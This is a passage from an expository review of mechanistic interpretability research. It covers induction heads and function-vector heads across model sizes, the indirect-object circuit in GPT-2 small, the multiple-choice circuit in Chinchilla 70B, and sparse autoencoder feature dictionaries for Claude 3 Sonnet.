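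They suggest two ways to make the method useful anyway. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look in them for patterns that may recur in other models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change through a bridge, which made the dense model favour the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Training a sparse model bridged to a frontier model might be affordable if the training text were limited to a narrow topic, such as deception.

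### From small pieces to large models

In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues argued for starting with small parts of a network. Claims about a whole network tend to be too vague to test, but a claim about a circuit, meaning a few connected neurons, can be precise enough to test because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. If claims about a model's behaviour can be broken down into claims about circuits, then circuits offer a firm foundation for explaining that behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the research programme that treats networks as features connected by understandable algorithms began with this work.

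This argument supports studying small pieces of networks, and the essay took its pieces from image classifiers of practical size. Studying small networks also requires assuming that large networks contain the same pieces. Gao and colleagues find it plausible that some circuit patterns appear in sparse and dense models of every size. As preliminary evidence, they report that the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models, about as consistently as for two dense models with different random starts. But the same tokens can be hard for two models because of the tokens themselves, even if the models share no circuits.

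The addition networks only weakly support that assumption. Clock and Pizza networks compute the answer differently even though they share a task, a data set and nearly the same architecture. Addition modulo 113 also has an exact mathematical solution that a researcher can recognise in the weights, whereas most of what a language model does has no known solution to compare with. The network has 128 dimensions for ten important directions, so it can represent them without superposition, which is probably the biggest obstacle in larger models. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models have more and bigger circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description at any size.

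Despite these objections, the work on grokking could still be useful in a more limited way if other abilities also form gradually inside a network before they show in its behaviour. This would be true even if no chatbot contains the addition network's clock-like structure. To find out whether other abilities form this way, researchers have to study particular circuits in particular language models, and they can do so only for a circuit that they can recognise in models of many sizes.

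## Induction heads followed across model sizes

Induction heads suit this kind of study because researchers can recognise them in a transformer of almost any size. An induction head is an attention head that continues a passage the way it continued earlier in the same text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Researchers at Anthropic first described them in 2021, in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then looked for them in 34 models with up to 13 billion weights, to find out whether they account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights.

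### Predicting C after A B C A B

Take the text A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The third position, which holds C, now also holds the information that B came before it.
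2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the last token, B. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so a position matches the query if the token before it was B. Only the third position does.
3. The induction head puts most of its attention on the third position, copies the token it finds there, and so raises the logit for C.

One layer is not enough because a head's attention score depends only on the contents of the two positions it connects. Without the previous-token head, the third position contains only C, and nothing links it to B.

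The procedure works for any tokens, including sequences that never occurred in training, so researchers can test for induction heads by feeding the model a string of random tokens twice. They count a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Some induction heads match more than one preceding token. In A B C X B D A B, the last B has two earlier continuations, C and D, and only a head that also takes the A into account will favour C.

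Models can pass the test using different mechanisms, just as addition networks can use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the last B to the first B and copies its position, 2. The induction head then shifts this by one and attends to position 3.

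### A jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by taking a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They called this the in-context learning score. It is negative for a model that benefits from the extra context, but they usually quote the size of the improvement. An improvement of 0.4 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms) means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on geometric average.

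"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers small models trained for the study, with one to six layers and with or without MLPs, and six models from Anthropic's other projects, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, the improvement from in-context learning was below 0.15 nats at first, rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during this rise, which happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or somewhat earlier in the small models. For a large model, this is the first 1 or 2% of training. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

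The change was large enough to produce a bump in the ordinary loss curve, the only stretch of training in which the curve got steeper instead of flatter. Most abilities that people find interesting in language models, such as arithmetic, affect far too little of ordinary text to do this. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models that had just gone through the change were much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They were worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. A circuit that copies earlier continuations should cause this mixture of gains and errors.

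Olsson and colleagues also tried to move the transition. They changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With this "smeared key", the third position in A B C A B can match a query for B without help from another head. If induction heads drive the transition, it should now occur in one-layer models and could come earlier in deeper ones. One-layer models did go through the transition, and two-layer models did so earlier than they had with ordinary keys. This is better evidence than induction heads forming at the same time as the transition, but Olsson and colleagues ran the experiment only on models with one or two layers.

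### Weaker evidence for larger models

For the most direct test, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from the small models, checkpoint by checkpoint, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, apparently because repetition helps a model more when it has become worse at ordinary prediction.

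They rated the evidence for two claims as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The first drop in the second row comes from the MLPs. In a model without them, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from the heads, so removing a head shows what it contributed. In a model with MLPs, some in-context learning could come from interactions between MLPs and heads, so the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret.

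Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the six large models. They point out that the compute required grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes longer. The smallest of the six has 32 heads and the largest has 1,600. A run of the largest takes about a thousand times as much compute as a run of the smallest, so a full set of ablations would take about 50,000 times as much.

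Even the correlational evidence is weaker for large models. The small models had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so around 50 fell within a window of 2.5 billion tokens. The large models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each at twice as many steps as the one before. Most of the large models had checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, with just one in the window. Many things could change between checkpoints so far apart.

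Olsson and colleagues offered examples from the 13-billion-weight model instead of ablations. One of its induction heads copies random sequences, as any induction head does, but also attends to the matching words when the model translates between English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. So induction heads in large models can match by meaning as well as by exact token, but a few examples cannot show how much of the total they account for.

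The rest of the argument was by analogy. The curves for small and large models look alike, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. But the score makes this argument weak. It is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model, even though the larger model predicts text far better. Larger models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text, which the score misses because it compares tokens 50 and 500. Olsson and colleagues themselves thought that large models might form other circuits in the same window, and that above some size these might matter more than induction heads.

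### Smooth changes behind the jump

Other researchers returned to small models to find out why induction heads appear so suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. For a long time the model's accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing between the two labels it had just seen, and then it jumped to 99.99%.

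All eight heads in the second layer came to act as induction heads to some degree, and their contributions added up. The model still got about 98% right with the strongest head removed, and also with only that head left. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so ablating heads one at a time would have understated what most of them can do. The model could also learn the task with just one head in the second layer, though more slowly.

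To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation at its correct final form from the start of training and watched how the model learned the rest. This let them isolate three parts, each of which the model learns smoothly on its own:

- copying the previous token's identity forward
- matching the query to the right key
- copying the chosen label to the output

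A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how three smooth processes can produce a jump. Suppose a model's output is the product abc, the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and all three numbers start at 0.1. The gradient on a has size bc(1 − abc), or about 0.01. If b and c were instead fixed at 1 from the start, the gradient would be 0.9, 90 times as large. When all three can change, each grows slowly at first because the other two are small, and the loss barely moves. As they grow, they speed up one another's growth, and the loss falls steeply.

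Knowing the parts also helped explain when the jump happened. Training on more characters made the model slower to learn matching, using more labels made it slower to learn copying, and either change delayed the jump. Because a model learns each part much faster in isolation, Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could use clamped runs to estimate how a change in the data will affect learning, without training every model to the end. Clamped runs offer more than the progress measures for grokking did, but they also require knowing the mechanism in advance.

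Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for how long an induction head takes to form. In a simplified transformer on a minimal task, they found that movement along just three dimensions of weight space accounts for its formation. The time required grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple it. Both studies used small transformers and artificial tasks, and neither predicts the timing for a large model trained on ordinary text.

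### Learning a task from examples

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than a falling loss. The prompt contains several examples of a task, and the model has to apply the task to a new case. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it should answer "late". A head that only copies what followed a word's previous occurrence can't help here, because "early" hasn't appeared before.

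Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found another mechanism that could explain in-context learning. Certain attention heads produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. Adding the vector for antonyms to the residual stream can make a model give antonyms even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Researchers find function-vector heads by a form of activation patching. They average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as antonyms. Then they shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and replace the head's output with the stored average. The head's score is

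P(right answer with the average inserted) − P(right answer without it),

averaged over prompts and tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. However, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, so an experiment that removes the strongest induction heads can easily remove some function-vector heads too. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They tested the resulting models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

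In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads seriously reduced accuracy, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both kinds mattered about equally. Earlier work had established the importance of induction heads mainly in small models, where they were easiest to study.

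On Olsson's score, the results were nearly the reverse. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although this difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent disagreement, though not all of it, therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. In models below 160 million weights, removing either kind of head changed the score little more than removing random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models. The ablations spared heads that score high on both measures, which may account for some of this discrepancy.

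Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each of seven models from Pythia, a public model family. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. They found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone towards the more complex function-vector mechanism.

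These heads may instead do both jobs throughout, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. However, heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores are also important for few-shot learning, which counts against this explanation. The stepping-stone account is also incomplete, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop, which would be a much better test than comparing checkpoints.

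Later work shows that the balance depends on the task and the architecture as well as on size. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to infer the structure of artificial token sequences from context. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three. Induction heads can therefore be essential even at a model size where Yin and Steinhardt found them dispensable for few-shot tasks.

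*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But the other two models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary transformer did, so a result about one architecture may not hold for another, even at the same size.

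### What carries over to larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, over 300 billion tokens of training. Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the types of component behind them, after similar numbers of tokens. Individual heads sometimes lost a role and others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Fairly small models can learn these tasks, so the consistency may not extend to abilities that only large models have.

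Induction heads use the same algorithm across model sizes and form at roughly the same point in training. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes at about 2 billion tokens, close to the window that Olsson and colleagues found in different models. The particular heads differ between models, so a researcher has to search each model again, although induction heads usually turn up in the early-middle layers. Pythia's 70-million-weight model has 48 heads to search, and its 6.9-billion-weight model has 1,024.

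The share of an ability that the circuit explains in small models doesn't carry over to larger ones either. Someone who had studied only small models in 2022 could have correctly predicted that a much larger model would form induction heads early in training, but would probably have overestimated the heads' importance for few-shot learning. Measuring function-vector scores might not have corrected the mistake, because Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in those scores with model size, even though removing the function-vector heads had a greater effect in larger models.

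Comparing sizes required white-box access to every model in a family, and finding when the heads formed also required checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had both for their employer's models, while Yin and Steinhardt could download theirs. Clamping requires control of the training run, because saved checkpoints show only what happened without the intervention. Computing the in-context learning score and finding the jump requires only the probabilities that successive checkpoints assign to the tokens of a text, but learning which heads were responsible requires looking inside the models.

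## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the circuit that Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions, an ability that two smaller models in the same family lacked. Chinchilla, the largest of the family, has 70 billion weights and was closed to outsiders. Most earlier work on circuits had used far smaller models. The most detailed example was a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. The researchers who found that circuit devised tests that became a standard for later claims.

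### Choosing between two names in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small chooses the name that completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, making it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name.

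A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Three groups of attention heads do most of this.

1. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record where the first one was.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last token, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
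3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two induction heads help the duplicate-token heads. Their output here points to the first "John" instead of promoting the next token. A head that passes the standard induction test can therefore have a different function in a particular task.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. Replacing it only on the direct route to the logits, for instance, measures the head's direct influence and leaves out its effects through other heads. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names in them.

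When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also found heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, although the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28.

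### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads show how easily a researcher can miss part of a mechanism, so Wang and colleagues defined three tests. Let F be the average logit difference between the two names, M the whole model, and C the circuit. They ran C with every head outside it fixed at its average output.

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
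- Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. For every set K of the circuit's parts, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality requires every part to be needed. For each part v there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

Completeness checks whether an explanation has missed redundant circuits. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who has found only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if she removes that circuit, the model can still do the task with the other one, while her explanation has no components left to do it.

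The IOI circuit passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of parts or whole groups of heads. They couldn't try every set, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, so they also searched for sets on which the circuit would do badly. The worst one produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. In the minimality test, every part made a difference of at least 1%.

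Faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the fuller circuit did, so a researcher who relied on faithfulness would have preferred the less complete explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If the circuit finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary's good day just before John hands over a bottle of milk, so that each name appeared twice, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing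 the circuit.

IOI remains a common test case because the right answer is a single token and researchers can vary the sentences in controlled ways. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it in the same model to study how failures show up in the activations. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

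### An ability that the smaller Chinchilla models lacked

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared three sizes of Chinchilla model on MMLU. The benchmark has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting, and guessing scores 25%. The researchers gave the models five worked examples before each question and scored them in two ways, by the letter the model chose and by the answer text it gave the highest probability.

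| Size of model | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to choose the correct letter. To check this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options is identical to a given word fragment. Again, only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not how to choose the correct one.

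The team therefore needed the 70-billion-weight model, but only because the smaller models tested in this family couldn't do the task. They suspected that the ability came late because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because it was inherently hard to learn. Qwen 2.5 supports this, since it can do the task with 1.5 billion weights. The table also leaves a tenfold range of sizes untested, which matters for the dispute over whether such abilities appear suddenly. Because the circuit analysis covered only the largest model, nobody knows whether the 7-billion-weight model already had parts of the mechanism that could have been an early sign of the ability.

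### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. Patching every one of them would take thousands of runs for each pair of prompts. Lieberum and colleagues began with logit attribution, which needs only one run per prompt because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream. If a component wrote the vector f, its direct contribution to the logits is

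Δ = W f / r,

where W is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits and r is the number by which the model rescales the stream just before that step. The researchers then subtracted the component's average contribution to the four letters. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit for B and 0.2 to each of the others, the average is 0.4 and the head's net effect on B is 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) A component that raises all four letters equally gets zero, because it doesn't help to choose between them.

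Forty-five components, less than 1% of the total, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect, averaged over 128 questions from six topics on which Chinchilla does well. These components were 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs.

Logit attribution misses any effect a component has through later components, so the team then patched each of the 45 with its activation from a question that had a different right answer. The direct effects from logit attribution agreed only loosely with the total effects from patching. The researchers couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, or why nearly all 45 had negative total effects when B was the right answer. Patching all 45 together gave clearer results. Chinchilla mostly switched to the answer of the question that the activations came from, and the patching recovered most of its accuracy and most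 of the loss.

This result is weaker than the 87% for the IOI circuit, though both seem to cover most of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside their circuit. Lieberum and colleagues left the rest of Chinchilla running and replaced only components near the output, after the model had already computed the answer. Their experiment shows that the 45 components carry the choice of letter, but it doesn't explain how the model determines which answer is correct. They deliberately left that question aside, and they report no equivalent of the completeness and minimality tests.

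### What the correct-letter heads do

The 32 heads fall into four rough groups by where they attend from the last token of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer. "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, and "uniform" heads attend about equally to all four. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen an existing signal. Most of the 13 MLPs also specialise, strongly favouring one or two letters when these are correct. Chinchilla's general skill at multiple choice therefore comes partly from components specialised for particular letters.

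Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the correct-letter heads, which include the head with the largest direct effect. Their account has three steps.

1. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend from the last token to the end of the right answer's text and bring information about it to the last position.
2. A correct-letter head uses this information to form its query, which matches the key at the right label.
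3. The head copies the letter it finds there to the output. MLPs in earlier layers have already written the letter's identity at that position.

Chinchilla's heads attend to the labels. A more obvious design would copy each label forward into the answer text after it and then attend to the right text, much as an induction head finds a token by what came before it. Each label comes before its answer, and a position can draw only on earlier positions, so the label B can't contain any information about answer B. The model must mostly select an answer elsewhere and use these heads to look up its letter. Lieberum and colleagues didn't find out how the content gatherers identify the right answer, and they left several connections in their circuit diagram unproven.

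### Queries and keys in three dimensions

To find out what information the correct-letter heads match, the team collected their queries and keys on 1,024 questions. They split each into its average over all the questions and its deviation from that average:

q · k = (q̄ + δq) · (k̄ + δk) = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

Only the last term carried much information about which label was correct. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which data vary most, showed that three directions captured about 65 to 80% of the variance in these deviations. When the researchers computed attention from those three directions alone, the heads worked as well as they did with their full queries and keys.

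The keys for A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the corner for the right answer. In an ideal tetrahedron with corners at distance 1 from the centre, a query for B has a dot product of 1 with the key for B and −1/3 with each of the other three. The real queries are more scattered than the keys, which may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

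The number three is expected, because any four points fit into three dimensions. The experiment shows that those three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys are enough for the heads to choose among these four labels.

### Where the explanation failed

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that B means "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. To check, they changed the questions and tested the three-dimensional version again.

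| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, in place of A to D | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| 1 to 4 in place of A to D | Chinchilla itself does badly, and the heads seem to contribute nothing |

When the labels were random capital letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which weakened the match between them. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and the identity of the letters A to D. When the labels were numbers, the heads attended to them almost not at all.

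The team summarised a correct-letter head in a few lines of pseudocode that number the items, look up the number of the right one, and output its label. They consider this true only to a first approximation and doubt that it could predict what the head does with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, were able to use their account to write sentences that made the model they studied fail. The account of Chinchilla is reliable for the questions it came from and for the artificial questions, where largely the same components were responsible for the answers.

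### Multiple-choice circuits in open models

All seven members of the team worked at Google DeepMind and had white-box access, which they used to read activations throughout the network and change them during a run. Colleagues had to accommodate changes to the company's systems to make this possible. János Kramár extensively redesigned the team's code to work with large models. In his forum post *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which shares its title with the paper he co-wrote, Nanda reported that nothing fundamental broke at this size. But he described the search as a "many month manual slog" and thought that researchers could study the same messiness more quickly in small models.

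In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) later studied multiple-choice answering in three models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Olmo with 7 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion. They gave each model the same question with its answers in a different order and patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Olmo, layer 24 determined the choice, mainly through a single attention head, and later layers raised the probability of the chosen letter. As in Chinchilla, a small number of heads accounted for most of the effect. Olmo's MLPs, however, raised all four letters together, while most of Chinchilla's important MLPs favoured one or two.

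Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a possible reason unusual labels cause trouble. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the question, and switched to the right symbols only in later layers. Patching between lettered and numbered versions of a question pointed to layer 29 of Olmo instead of layer 24. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's place in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that place. Chinchilla's heads seem to mix the two kinds of information, so the models may use different algorithms.

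Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used multiple-choice questions to study why a model abandons a right answer after reading a passage arguing for a wrong one. They tested Llama-3, Qwen-3, Olmo-2 and Gemma-3 on questions where the passage had changed the model's answer. In every model, they recovered much of the right answer's probability by restoring the output of one or a few attention heads in the middle layers to what it had been without the passage. In Llama-3, the strongest effect came from one head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. The passage redirects that head's attention.

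That head's outputs also form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each option. Any four distinct clusters would fit this shape, so it is weak evidence that Llama-3 and Chinchilla use the same mechanism. Sun and colleagues also distinguish their heads from the correct-letter heads. Their study goes further than the Chinchilla study in tracing the cause back to the input. Earlier heads read keywords in the passage and change a single direction in the activations, which controls where the layer-17 head attends. The team used this finding to design a small change to the weights that makes the model less sensitive to persuasion.

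Size may not be the main obstacle to such work. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) used only public weights and data to compare circuits, including those for IOI, in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. It reported that circuits were more concentrated and more stable in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, than in models of similar size with ordinary attention. But the two families also differ in their training data, so attention may not fully explain the difference.

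Outsiders no longer need a laboratory's help to study how a model answers multiple-choice questions. Wiegreffe's team worked at two universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, but they needed no special access to Llama or Qwen. They also published their code and test questions. Outsiders still cannot rerun the experiments on Chinchilla itself, or run similar ones on any ability that only closed models have.

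## Feature dictionaries for production models

Researchers build a feature dictionary from a model's activations, whereas circuit studies start from a behaviour, such as choosing the right letter, and look for the components responsible for it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a closely related method, to build dictionaries with millions of entries for large models.

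### How an autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This gives a strength fᵢ for each feature in the dictionary, which has many more entries than x has numbers. The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

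x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant. Training adjusts both layers to reduce this loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature, scaled by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because otherwise the autoencoder could halve it, without changing x̂, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

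An example with three features in a plane can show what the penalty does. The feature directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) are 120 degrees apart, b is zero, and λ = 0.1. Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 2, so x = (2, 0).

| Strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
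| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The descriptions in the second and third rows both reconstruct x exactly, because the three directions sum to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. Only the penalty gives the description with one active feature a better score.

The last row has the lowest loss, but its strength is slightly too low because the penalty makes every feature look a little weaker than it is. Later designs avoid this by limiting how many features are active instead of how strong they are. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes any strength below a threshold that it learns for each feature.

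A different flaw appears when two features occur together. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87), and the correct description has a penalty of 0.2. Adding a dictionary entry that points at (0.5, 0.87) reduces the penalty to 0.1. Training can therefore favour one entry for "red square" over separate entries for red and for square. Researchers have seen this in toy models, but nobody knows how common it is in large ones.

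### 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first tried the method on a one-layer transformer in 2023, which left doubt about whether it would work on a model of practical size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic had released that March and has since replaced. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer's residual stream, which is narrower than the MLP layer and seemed likely to hold abstract features.

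| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A feature counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the count could include live features for very rare things. With all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

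The last column of the table shows feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends on the dictionary's size.

Many features were surprisingly general. One for the Golden Gate Bridge activated on text about the bridge in several languages and also on pictures of it, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others activated at a particular position in a list, whatever the item was. Lieberum and colleagues had guessed that Chinchilla's correct-letter heads use this kind of information. Another feature, similar to the function vectors behind few-shot learning, represented addition in code. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at five times its maximum strength, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, with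 the explanation that the function returned the sum.

To test whether features are easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict the activations of each from its description. The predictions were much more accurate for features. The features also mostly didn't duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of those checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

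### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To learn what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often the names occur in text like the autoencoder's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't.

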